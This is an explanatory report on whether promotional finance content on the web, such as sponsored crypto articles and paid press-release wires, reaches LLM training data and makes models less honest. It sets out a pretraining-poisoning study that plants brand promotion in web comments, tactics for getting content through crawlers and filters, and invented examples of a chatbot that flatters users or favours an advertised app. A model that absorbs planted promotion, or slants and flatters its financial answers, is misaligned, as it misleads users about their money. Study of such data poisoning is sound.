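# Promotional finance content in web training data and its effect on the honesty of language models

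## What is promotional finance content, and how could it make a model less honest?

Promotional finance content is text meant to get readers to buy, hold or sign up for a financial product, whether or not the writer discloses that purpose. Examples include sponsored articles about new cryptocurrencies and many "best broker" lists whose publishers earn a commission. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text on the web, and some of that text is promotional. It is still an open question whether this changes what the models tell people about money, and most of the evidence is indirect.

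A typical example is an undated article on the website of the Kearney Hub, a Nebraska newspaper, aimed at people who search for "crypto to buy now". According to a notice at the top, the paper's owner, Lee Enterprises, may earn affiliate commissions, which are payments for sending customers to a seller through a link. The notice also states that the newsroom had no role in the article and that all opinions are those of the advertiser, who is not named. The article is mild. Its writer warns readers off coins that have just risen 300%, tells them to start small, and concedes that "No one can tell you exactly what crypto you should buy today". The writer also mentions one app, Best Wallet, five times, the last time as the place to find an up-to-date list of coins. The Hickory Record, a North Carolina paper, carries the same text almost word for word.

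Suppose someone asks a chatbot the same question, and it answers that nobody can predict the market, that many investors begin with Bitcoin and Ethereum, and that a tool like Best Wallet helps to compare newer coins. This invented answer roughly summarizes the article, but it omits the commission notice, which readers of the newspaper can at least see.

People act on such answers. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence'* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with an obvious interest in the result, and the figure doesn't show why the advice was bad.

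### From web page to chatbot

Training starts with a web crawl, a mass automatic download of pages. The main public one is Common Crawl, which adds around 20 terabytes of text a month, according to *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-Mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024). Software then extracts the readable text from each page and throws away menus, footers and code.

Most of what remains is poor, so developers use quality filters to decide which pages to keep. Some filters are simple rules that drop a page if it is too short, if more than 90% of its lines start with bullets, or if it contains "lorem ipsum" or a banned word. Others are classifiers, small models trained to recognise text resembling a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. Developers also remove duplicates, which are very common. None of the rules that Perełkiewicz and Poświata list concerns who paid for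 a page, so a tidy, well-punctuated advertisement is no more likely to fail them than any other tidy page.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in the surviving text from the ones before it. It learns from an advertiser's copy in the same way as from an economist's lecture. If many pages follow the words "the best crypto to buy now is" with the same few names, the model assigns those names a higher probability after that phrase. This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

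Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example instructions with good replies, and then usually on ratings or rewards that favour some answers over others. At this stage they can teach it to add warnings or to decline to choose a cryptocurrency for the user.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch live web pages and place them in the model's context while it answers. A recommendation for Best Wallet could therefore come from a page the chatbot just fetched rather than from its training.

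### Where promotion begins and ends

British law offers a workable definition of promotional finance content. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts any "invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity" that a person communicates in the course of business. In its guidance on that section, the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), applies an objective test. The communication must have the purpose or intent of leading a person to invest, and it must be promotional in nature. The FCA contrasts this with communications that seek only to inform or educate people about how investments work or what their risks are.

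Content can meet that test whether or not it is true or legal. The Act lets authorised firms promote investments, and lets others do so if an authorised firm has approved the content, so promotion can be legal, unlike fraud. *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and partner newsrooms, describes fraudulent promotions in which invented news stories with the faces of Elon Musk or Kylian Mbappé lead to sites for "crypto robots" that supposedly trade by themselves. A fact-checker can refute those pages, but the Kearney Hub article contains very little that a fact-checker could check.

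Honest financial journalism can have the same kind of headline as promotion. *Best Crypto to Buy in December 2026* (Daodu, 2026), on the news site 24/7 Wall St., has a title that an affiliate might have chosen, but its summary begins with the news that five major coins had each lost more than a fifth of their value in a month. Neutral product information, such as a fee schedule or an explanation of how a wallet stores keys, may well help a sale, but the writer's aim is to help the reader understand the product.

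Many real pages fall between these types:

- **A sponsored article.** Brave New Coin's *Best Crypto To Buy Now with $100* (2026) carries a "Sponsored Article" label and ranks a one-cent token called PEPS first, ahead of Bitcoin and other established coins. PEPS is in presale, meaning that its makers are selling it before it trades on any exchange. The sponsor's target for one year is $35, a 3,500-fold rise. This is promotion, and the label does not change that. The label may also disappear when software extracts the text.
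- **An exchange's educational page.** The page okx-api.aperture.finance's *best crypto to buy now* (2025), apparently a copy of one by the exchange OKX, ranks ten coins to buy in October 2025. One column records whether OKX lists the coin, and the entry is "Yes" for all ten. The page does explain what each coin is for. Still, a ranking of things to buy, from a company that sells them, meets both parts of the FCA's test.
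- **A comparison site.** NerdWallet's *The 8 Best Crypto Exchanges, Platforms & Apps for 2026* discloses that partners pay when readers click, and its publisher denies that this affects the ratings. Finder's *Best crypto to buy now* also earns money from partners, but it tracks coins by market size and cautions that there is no guaranteed way to choose. These are the hardest cases. The payment is a reason for suspicion, and it does not settle the purpose of the text.
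- **An enthusiast's blog.** Someone who owns a coin and urges readers to buy it is promoting it, even if nobody pays. British law would probably leave this writer alone, since the blog is not a business. For a model in training the difference hardly matters, because the sentences are much the same.

Promotional content is hard to identify by its purpose because the purpose is often unclear from the text. Anyone counting promotional pages among billions has to rely on indirect signs, such as commission notices, tagged links or the word "sponsored" in a web address, and all of these miss the blogger.

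### Three kinds of dishonesty about money

Honesty here is a property of a model's answers, so judging it requires no view on whether the model has intentions. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) count a model as more honest if it answers "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge. They built their test on Pythia because its pretraining data is public, which let them take into account what the model had been trained on. Financial advice can go wrong in other ways too, and three of them can be tested.

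Calibration is the match between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right. Suppose that on 1 November 2026 a model put 90% confidence on Bitcoin ending the month higher. According to Daodu, Bitcoin, Ethereum, XRP, Solana and Chainlink each fell by more than 20% that month. One such miss proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten of its 90% claims. Missing on all five coins would prove little more, because they fell together. A fair test needs many questions, spread over months when prices rose and months when they fell. Promotional content could plausibly make a model's calibration worse, because promoters have little reason to publish forecasts of a fall.

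Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. Suppose a user excitedly says they have just put their savings into a one-cent presale token and asks if it was a good move. The model congratulates them on getting in early. When another user asks about the same token neutrally, the model warns that buyers could lose most of their money. The facts are the same in both conversations, so the difference between the answers measures the sycophancy.

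Persuasive framing is selecting and wording statements, true or false, to push a reader toward a choice. For example, the sponsored article on Brave New Coin reports that investors bought over 50,000 PEPS tokens in the week. This makes demand sound high, although 50,000 tokens cost only $500 at the advertised price of one cent each.

If the count is correct, the sentence is true but gives a false impression, and a whole answer can mislead in the same way. One way to do this is to choose a favorable comparison. In *Crypto to Buy Now*, an advertiser-supported guide on the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's website, Guberti notes that the altcoins under discussion (coins other than Bitcoin) have all beaten Bitcoin over the past 30 days. Guberti also advises readers to find coins by sorting price sites for recent top performers. Coins picked this way will nearly always have beaten Bitcoin recently, however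 they perform afterward.

Another method is to hedge. The Kearney Hub article claims only that Best Wallet is a place where "you may actually be able to evaluate" coins. No evidence could refute that claim, yet the reader learns of only one app and has nothing to compare it with. Omission can also mislead. Every sentence in the invented chatbot answer above is defensible, but the answer leaves out the fees, the commission and the option of buying nothing. Someone checking it one sentence at a time would find no fault. A better test is to compare what a reader believes after the answer with what they would believe if they had all the relevant facts.

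These faults can occur separately. For example, a model may give accurate odds for every cryptocurrency it discusses but discuss only those with the largest marketing budgets.

### The causal chain

For promotional text to make a trained model less honest, six things have to happen:

1. Someone publishes the text on the open web.
2. A crawler downloads the page.
3. The text survives extraction, deduplication and quality filtering.
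4. Training on it changes the base model.
5. The change survives post-training.
6. The change shows in the answers that people receive.

There is direct evidence that promotional finance content is published, because the pages are public and people in the trade describe their methods. Waugh (2026), in *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands*, quotes a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of making pages rank high in search results, on buying up established websites and "transforming those into casino sites and crypto sites". Crawling and filtering can also be measured directly, because Common Crawl and several filtered collections are public, though it is harder to measure how much of them is finance promotion. The leading AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

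The evidence is indirect from the fourth step onward. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without finance promotion and compares their honesty. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It studies short comments that an attacker might plant on other people's web pages to favour one brand over another.

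The researchers first estimated how often text posted in comment sections would reach training data. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. When the researchers replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text, 71.9% of it came through text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates suggests that such text would survive on about 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters they used. The estimate does not apply to affiliate articles, where the promotion is the main text of the page, so the comment-section factor drops out and extraction should keep most of it. Banner advertisements mostly stay out of training data because Common Crawl saves a page before the scripts that load the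 banners have run.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on web text with traces of brand promotion mixed in. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without promotion in the training text, the largest base model scored 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Its score rose to 63.7% when promotion made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

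Post-training undid most of this. After instruction training on clean examples, the largest model scored 54.0% at the 0.1% dose, against 51.3% for the same-sized model trained without the planted content. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is the best reason to doubt that promotion in pretraining matters much to a finished chatbot, but it is limited because commercial models are far larger, their post-training is different, and a preference for Citroën over Renault differs from a habit of overconfidence. Finance promotion is also more mixed than a planted campaign. One page promotes PEPS and the next promotes something else, so the brand preferences may partly cancel out. But the pages share the assumption that some coin is worth buying today, and that would not cancel out.

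Even this experiment doesn't test the last step, because its score compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences and doesn't measure what the model writes freely. Audits of finished chatbots do examine real answers, but an auditor who finds a slanted one usually cannot inspect the training data behind it, and has to rule out live search before attributing the slant to pretraining.

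## How does promotional finance text get onto the web and into crawls?

Most promotional finance text is on the web because somebody earns money when a reader acts on it. An affiliate site profits from any page that earns more in commissions than it costs to produce. If a broker pays $100 for each new account and a page costs $5 to produce with a language model, one sign-up pays for 20 pages. The publisher therefore has good reason to publish a separate page for every variation on "best crypto to buy now".

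Sellers can also pay for space directly. Some buy a single sponsored post, like the PEPS article on Brave New Coin. Others use a press-release wire, a service that sends one announcement to many websites. Traditional wires such as PR Newswire send announcements to journalists, who can ignore them. Crypto wires sell guaranteed placement instead, according to Finance Magnates, which covers the online trading industry. Some of the crypto wires' partner sites post the releases automatically, under the heading "Press Release" rather than "Sponsored Content". One wire, Mintfunnel, advertises more than 125 guaranteed placements for $12,999, or about $104 each.

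Promoters buy links as well as articles, because search engines rank a page higher when established sites link to it. Tal Shmuel Harel, co-founder of the public relations agency Chainstory, told Finance Magnates that the wires' business used to go by names such as "link building brokerage", and that people then arranged each placement by hand. Software now arranges placements at scale. A promoter can also buy an entire site with its existing links, as the SEO specialist in Waugh's article described. People trade expired domain names for the same reason. In *Page Rank in 2025*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Bertasi (2025) asked for comments on a project to find expired domains "that might be worth buying".

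The cheapest way to publish promotional finance text is to put it on somebody else's site. A wiki on the University of Geneva's domain hosts DigiFabWiki's *A Comprehensive Guide To Cryptocurrency News Release Distribution*. Phrases in it like "is actually an intricate undertaking" suggest that software swapped words in an older text. A user profile on EO College, an education site, advertises a crypto wire called IMCWire. A subdomain of the Mammoth Times, a local newspaper, carries a release in which ChainWireNOW (2026) promotes its own wire and claims to reach more than 1,200 outlets. A filter that scores pages by their domain would classify these texts as the work of a university, a school and a newspaper.

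### A count of crypto press releases

Chainstory analysed 2,893 crypto press releases from 16 June to 1 November 2025 and flagged the projects behind 62% of them as high-risk or outright scams, Finance Magnates reports. The figure was 90% for cloud mining, in which customers rent remote computers that supposedly earn cryptocurrency. More than half of all the releases announced routine events such as product tweaks, exchange listings and token sales. Only 58, or 2%, concerned anything more substantial, such as a merger, a funding round or a research report. Chainstory described the tone of 54% as "overstated", 19% as "promotional" and 10% as neutral.

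Chainstory has a stake in this result. According to IQ.wiki, it sells public relations and SEO services to crypto companies, so it competes with the wires for clients. CoinDesk's author page *Tal Harel* lists an article in which Harel argues that coverage earned from journalists is often worth more than paid posts. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and anyone with the releases could recount the mergers and judge the tone. The 62% is harder to check because it depends on what Chainstory considers high-risk, the judgement that a competitor's interest could most easily affect.

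The breakdown of the 62% is less reliable than the total. Hamilton, in *How Crypto Press Releases Became a Scam Amplifier*, divides it into 33% high-risk projects and 29% confirmed or likely scams. But the same table has a 10% "neutral" class, which appears to be the share of releases with a neutral tone, so the table seems to mix two scales. The article is on Securities.io, which may itself earn money when readers click links to the products it reviews.

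Promoters used press releases this way long before crypto. Finance Magnates cites data on 150 US cases from 2002 to 2015 in which promoters pumped up the price of penny stocks and then sold. Press releases featured in 73% of them.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl fetches only a small part of the web. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla study that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, Baack (2024) found that the selection is almost entirely automatic and gives priority to domains that other sites often link to.

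The main measure is harmonic centrality. For a host x (roughly, one website), the formula is:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other host y, and d(y, x) is the number of links in the shortest path from y to x. A host that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to x adds nothing.

Nagel (2017), in *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*, introduced a ranking of hosts by this measure and noted that it had "less influence from spam". The formula suggests why. A link farm is a group of sites that exist only to link to one another or to a target. If a promoter builds one from 1,000 new sites, with no links from anywhere else, it can add only about 1,000 to the target's score, which is very little in a graph of hundreds of millions of hosts.

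A link from an established site is worth far more. For example, a newspaper with 10,000 hosts linking to it directly and another million hosts two links away would have a score of 10,000 + 500,000 = 510,000. If a promoter bought one link from the newspaper to a new site, all those hosts could reach the new site in one more step. The new site's score would then be 1 + 5,000 + 333,333, or about 338,000, which is about two-thirds of the newspaper's score.

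PageRank, the other measure that Common Crawl publishes, gives a link from the newspaper less weight because it divides a site's influence among all the sites it links to. If the newspaper links to 10,000 sites, each gets only a small fraction. Harmonic centrality should therefore resist link farms well but do little to resist links from sponsored posts. That follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured how much bought finance links change what Common Crawl fetches.

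In a post on its web graph updated in February 2018, Common Crawl estimated that link-spam clusters possibly accounted for half or more of the hosts in the graph. But the 300,000 spam domains it identified supplied less than 2% of the pages in its October crawl (56 million out of 3.6 billion), and it planned to start penalising them. The crawler was therefore already avoiding most crude link spam, though these figures long predate today's machine-written pages and don't cover paid articles on real news sites.

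SEO practitioners now use both scores to estimate how visible a site is to AI systems, according to Common Crawl. *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (Common Crawl, 2026) describes a public tool that lets anyone look up a domain and follow its scores over time. A promoter could use it to check whether a batch of links had raised a site's scores.

Centrality is a poor guide to good text. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Compared with choosing hosts at random, choosing them by harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages, depending on which classifier defined quality, while a crawler with perfect information would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. In the real crawl of early 2024, Common Crawl's coverage of a host was almost unrelated to the host's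 quality (a correlation of −0.08 across 5.65 million hosts). Ostendorff estimates that the crawl missed 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. Among the sites whose type Ostendorff could identify, news outlets and scholarly repositories dominated.

Ostendorff proposes sampling three pages from each host, scoring them with a classifier, and fetching more from the hosts that score well. In simulations this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. It would also reduce the value of a bought link, since a promoter's site would need pages that score well, though that may not be hard for a tidy affiliate site. The crawler would also fetch more from a newspaper with good journalism, including any sponsored articles on the same host. Ostendorff did not test for spam or bought links, but cites a 2007 study by Castillo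 and colleagues in which link patterns helped to identify spam better than page content alone. Links may therefore be more useful for catching spam than for finding good pages.

In 2023, Schaul, Chen and Tiku of the Washington Post ranked the domains in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google built, by how much text each contributed. Such a ranking can show that a site with investment tips is a large source, but it doesn't separate the site's journalism from its sales copy. It also misses promotion spread thinly over thousands of newspapers and blogs.

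### Do blocked crawlers leave more room for promoters?

A site can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in robots.txt, a public file of instructions that crawlers can ignore. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. In September 2023, 4.8% of the reputable sites and 1.0% of the misinformation sites fully disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. By May 2025, the figures were 48.3% and 3.1%.

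Some sites also refuse to serve pages to a crawler, whatever their robots.txt file says. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites almost disappears here, with 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appearing to block Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way.

Finance promoters want readers and have little reason to block crawlers, so they may be taking up a growing share of training data. Misinformation sites are an imperfect stand-in for them, and shopping sites are probably a closer one. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) surveyed the million most visited websites and found that 4.0% of shopping sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, compared with more than 14% of news and politics sites. Among news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it.

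Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that in FineWeb, a filtered English collection made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from outlets with that rating fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. They do not claim that blocking caused the fall.

Promoters' overall share would barely change. If the lost 0.2 percentage points went to all other text in proportion, a category with 1% of the tokens would now have about 1.002%. But if promotion's share stayed the same while factual news fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, the ratio of promotion to factual news would rise by 77%. This could matter for questions about an obscure crypto token that perhaps only its promoters and a few reporters have written about.

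Other findings weaken the inference. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so there is no sign of a general decline in quality. Some publishers, including the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements, so OpenAI may lose less news than developers who depend on Common Crawl. A newspaper that blocks CCBot from its whole site also keeps its own sponsored articles out of Common Crawl. A publisher like the Kearney Hub's owner would therefore remove both promotion and journalism, and nobody appears to have measured the net effect for finance.

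### Writing for the training set

Some businesses want to be crawled. In *From SEO to AIO*, a post on Common Crawl's blog, Burns (2025) urged firms to make sure their content is in AI training data. Burns is Common Crawl's web intelligence lead and also works in SEO at U.S. Bank. Burns advised businesses in general to check that they aren't blocking AI crawlers by accident, publish in English as well as the local language, and syndicate content across several domains, because syndication "increases the odds that your content survives preprocessing".

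Syndicating an article should make it more likely to enter a training set, because only one copy has to get in. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of being collected, a single copy will probably be left out, but the chance that at least one of 100 copies gets in is over 99%. Real copies on similar sites would not be independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, this gives the wires a selling point that they lack in ordinary search. According to Finance Magnates, search engines typically show only one version of a duplicated release and hide the rest, so a client who pays for 100 placements gets little visibility.

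Burns offers less evidence that being in training data brings in customers. The main example is Burns's own motorcycle repair shop, whose customers reported that ChatGPT had recommended it, but ChatGPT could have found the shop through live search. Common Crawl has since marked Burns's post as obsolete without giving a reason there. The label is not necessarily a retraction, since Nagel's technical post from 2017 also has it.

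### Tracing one publisher's text

Researchers can test whether a publisher's pages have reached a crawl, and sometimes whether a model has memorised them. The best example is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), in which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) audited the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites that has published millions of articles.

The researchers first searched Common Crawl's public index for pages from the network's English-language site. They found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers find its pages by listing them in a file called a sitemap. Each crawl collects roughly two billion pages, so 40,000 is a tiny share of the total, but it could be a large share of the pages on a narrow subject.

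The audit used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, to test for memorisation. The test was to give the model the opening sentence of an article and check whether it continued with the original text. A base model suits this test because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. But this model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the audit could not establish whether any model had memorised Pravda's text.

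The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any content from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

The most relevant result for finance concerns Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content. Many of its pages load their text by script, as banner advertisements do, so the archived copies the researchers checked had no article text. Paid press releases on the same domains were in plain HTML, and the crawler captured them. The model reproduced almost verbatim a release announcing a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from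 announcements linked to the firms. At least some text from paid wires therefore passed Meta's filters, though the model may have learned the CGTN release from a different website, because wires distribute many copies.

A similar audit of finance promoters would start with a dated list of pages known to be paid for. The releases could come from Chainstory's sample and the addresses from the wires' own coverage reports. The auditor would look up each address in Common Crawl's index and open the archived copy to check that it contains the text.

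The releases probably make up a small share of a crawl. If all 2,893 ran on 100 sites each and Common Crawl fetched every copy, they would be about 0.014% of a two-billion-page crawl. That is above the level tested in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, where promotion at 0.001% of training tokens was enough to shift a base model's brand preferences. Perfect deduplication would cut the releases to about 0.00014%, well below that level. The comparison is rough because pages differ in length and the releases promote many different products.

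For the memorisation test, the auditor would need an open base model whose training data extends past November 2025. Crypto releases are formulaic, and a good model can often continue one that wasn't in its training data, so the prompts would have to ask for details that can't be predicted, such as an odd presale price or a contact number. Releases from the same wires dated after the model's cut-off would provide a control. If the model completes those equally well, its success on the earlier releases isn't evidence of memorisation. A failed test wouldn't show that the releases were absent from the training data, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Where developers publish the whole training collection, as with Dolma 3, the auditor can search it for the releases.

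## How much finance promotion survives into training data?

Finance promotion probably makes up less than 1% of the text in open training collections after filtering. Nobody appears to have published a direct count, so this rough estimate multiplies the measured share of web text about finance and business by the measured share in formats that sellers commonly use. This gives about 1.5% of tokens before quality filtering and about 0.4% after.

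### Sorting web pages by topic and format

Both shares come from WebOrganizer, a system for labelling web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) defines 24 topics, such as Health, and 24 formats, such as Tutorial. WebOrganizer gives every page one topic and one format. A bank's press release about a new savings account would have the topic Finance & Business and the format News (Org.), short for organisational news.

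The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to label about 100,000 pages. Running such a large model on a whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained two small classifiers to imitate it, one for topics and one for formats. On test pages where the large model's confidence was at least 75%, the topic classifier matched its labels 93.5% of the time and the format classifier 91.8%.

WebOrganizer's shares come from a labelled corpus of 200 billion tokens, which remained after simple rules and deduplication removed about 88% of 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. The shares therefore describe text that has passed the early filters but not yet a quality classifier.

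### What each filter catches

Developers usually start with a blocklist of web addresses. In the pipeline that *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes for an Arabic model, software drops a page if its address is on the list or contains a listed keyword. *From Data to Device* (2026), which covers a small German model, describes the aim as keeping out low-quality or potentially harmful sources. A blocklist can stop a known scam site, but it misses a promoter's new domain until someone adds it. To stop the sponsored article on the Kearney Hub's website, it would have to block either that address or the whole newspaper.

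Heuristic rules come next, and they test surface features of the text. Many developers copy DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which set limits on length, symbols and repetition and require a few common English words such as "the" and "with". These rules should catch bare tables of coin prices and pages stuffed with keywords, but they are much less likely to catch a sales pitch written in ordinary paragraphs.

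In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured how such rules affect different kinds of website. They sorted 10.3 million sites into 50 groups by the wording of their "about" pages, then ran the Gopher rules on one random page from each site. The rules removed 20% of pages in the group whose typical words were "financial" and "clients", one of the lowest rates, compared with 40% in the "online, store" group and 47% in the "fashion, women" group. Shop pages often consist of product names and specifications, whereas financial firms tend to write in full sentences. The study doesn't separate promotional pages from other pages on the same sites, but it gives no reason to think that heuristic rules remove an unusually large share of finance pages.

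Some rules delete single lines and keep the rest of the page. Google's C4 collection, for example, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. That rule would delete the label "Sponsored Article", which doesn't end in one, and keep the article below it. *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that aims to cut bad lines wherever possible instead of rejecting the page. This saves useful text, but it could also separate more advertisements from their labels.

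Deduplication can have the same effect. *Dolma* (2024) describes a pipeline that removes duplicate pages near the start and duplicate paragraphs at the end. If a newspaper group prints the same commission notice above thousands of articles, the last step could delete nearly every copy of the notice and leave the articles. Nobody appears to have measured how often sponsorship notices are lost in either way.

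Deduplication works well against press-release wires because it can reduce 100 identical copies to one. It works less well against affiliates who write a separate page for every search phrase or use software to swap words in an old text. It made no difference to the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

Their experiment gives a rough idea of how much the other stages remove. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the heuristic rules. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which gives the overall rate of 5.5% mentioned earlier. An English affiliate article should pass an English-language filter. If the pass rates for the other two stages were the same, about 14% of such articles would survive, though a tidy article would probably survive more often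 than a page with a comment section.

### What quality classifiers count as quality

In the last stage, a classifier usually scores each page, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages. Wettig and colleagues tested two widely used classifiers. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value by imitating a larger model's ratings. DCLM-fasttext gives higher scores to text that resembles a set of good examples. According to *FLUX*, those examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

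Neither classifier scores a page's commercial purpose. A guide to choosing a crypto exchange can give educational explanations of fees, wallets and identity checks while steering readers to the exchange that pays the publisher the highest commission. Its question-and-answer style may also resemble the positive examples used to train DCLM-fasttext.

Newer quality filters often use a language model with written instructions, which can mention advertising directly. The instructions in *TBDFiltering* (2026) give a score of zero to "deceptive or purely manipulative advertising with zero informational value", but count product descriptions as useful if they clearly list features or benefits. *ReScraper* (2026) uses a similar test for cleaned pages, rejecting spam and ads but accepting any text that "a reader can learn something from". A pop-up advertisement for the PEPS token would probably fail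 both tests. The sponsored article about PEPS might pass, because it also describes Bitcoin and other coins.

*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a filter that scores pages on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any page that falls below the threshold on any of the four. The filter reduced the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A page written by a professional copywriter can meet at least the first three criteria.

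### The estimate

Finance & Business accounts for 7.5% of the tokens in the WebOrganizer corpus. It is the third-largest topic, after entertainment and politics. Four formats are the most obvious places to look for promotion:

- **Product pages** describe and promote a product or service.
- **Organisational news** includes press releases and company blog posts.
- **Listicles** are articles in the form of a list, such as "Top 10" articles.
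- **Spam and ads** are pages made up mainly of spam, stuffed keywords or short advertisements.

Together these formats make up 20.2% of tokens. If finance pages had the same mix of formats as all other pages, the overlap would be 7.5% × 20.2%, or about 1.5%, which is 3 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

Wettig and colleagues also applied each classifier to the corpus and kept the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens. The table gives their shares at each point, and the last row uses the same multiplication.

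| Share of tokens | Before quality filter | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance & Business (topic) | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| The four formats together | 20.2% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| **Estimated finance promotion** | **1.5%** | **0.37%** | **0.47%** |

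On this estimate, the FineWeb-Edu classifier reduces the 3 billion tokens of finance promotion to about 110 million, and DCLM-fasttext reduces them to about 140 million. Only 4% to 5% of the finance promotion survives, compared with 15% of the corpus as a whole.

The filters also change which kinds of promotion remain. Spam falls to about a quarter of its original share under FineWeb-Edu and to less than two-thirds under DCLM-fasttext, while listicles keep nearly all of theirs. Listicles make up 15% of the text in the four formats before filtering and 39% after DCLM-fasttext. How much press-release text survives depends heavily on the classifier, since organisational news keeps most of its share under FineWeb-Edu but loses more than 80% of it under DCLM-fasttext. The filtered training data would therefore contain fewer crude advertisements, and listicles such as "The 10 best crypto exchanges"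 would make up a larger part of the remaining promotion.

Tuning the data for test scores could raise the share of listicles further. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on different mixtures of formats, then used the results to predict the best mixture of each for two common tests, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage). The predicted mixture of formats contained almost no spam, but listicles rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. With finance at 3.5% of the predicted mixture of topics, the estimate for finance promotion is about 0.41%, close to the results for the two quality classifiers.

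### Why the estimate could be too high

The Finance & Business topic includes taxes, insurance, credit cards, marketing and human resources as well as investments. A product page for payroll software and a central bank's press release about interest rates both count toward the 1.5%.

In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found that finance was among the least common subjects, along with law and science. This seems to contradict finance's third place in WebOrganizer. Parmar and colleagues probably used a narrower category, since they describe finance as a technical domain and suggest adding company filings to make up for the shortage. They also counted documents, whereas Wettig and colleagues counted tokens.

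If only a fifth of the estimated text promoted investments, the share after filtering would be 0.07% to 0.09%. That is still at least 70 times the 0.001% dose that shifted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment, though real finance promotion is less consistent than a planted campaign.

### Why the estimate could be too low

A lot of promotion doesn't look like promotion. WebOrganizer's classifiers use only a page's address and text, so they may well label a sponsored article as a news article if it reads like one. They would probably label a coin owner's post urging readers to buy the coin as a personal blog.

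Personal blogs are the largest format, with 22.9% of tokens before quality filtering and 26.0% after DCLM-fasttext. By the same multiplication, finance blogs would make up about 1.5% of the text after that filter, about three times the 0.47% estimated for all four promotional formats. Nobody appears to know what proportion of finance blogs promote a product, but if one in ten did, the promotional total would rise to about 0.62%.

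Some crypto promotion may also fall outside the finance topic. A page that sells a trading app could count as software, and WebOrganizer places gambling under games.

### How much does the independence assumption matter?

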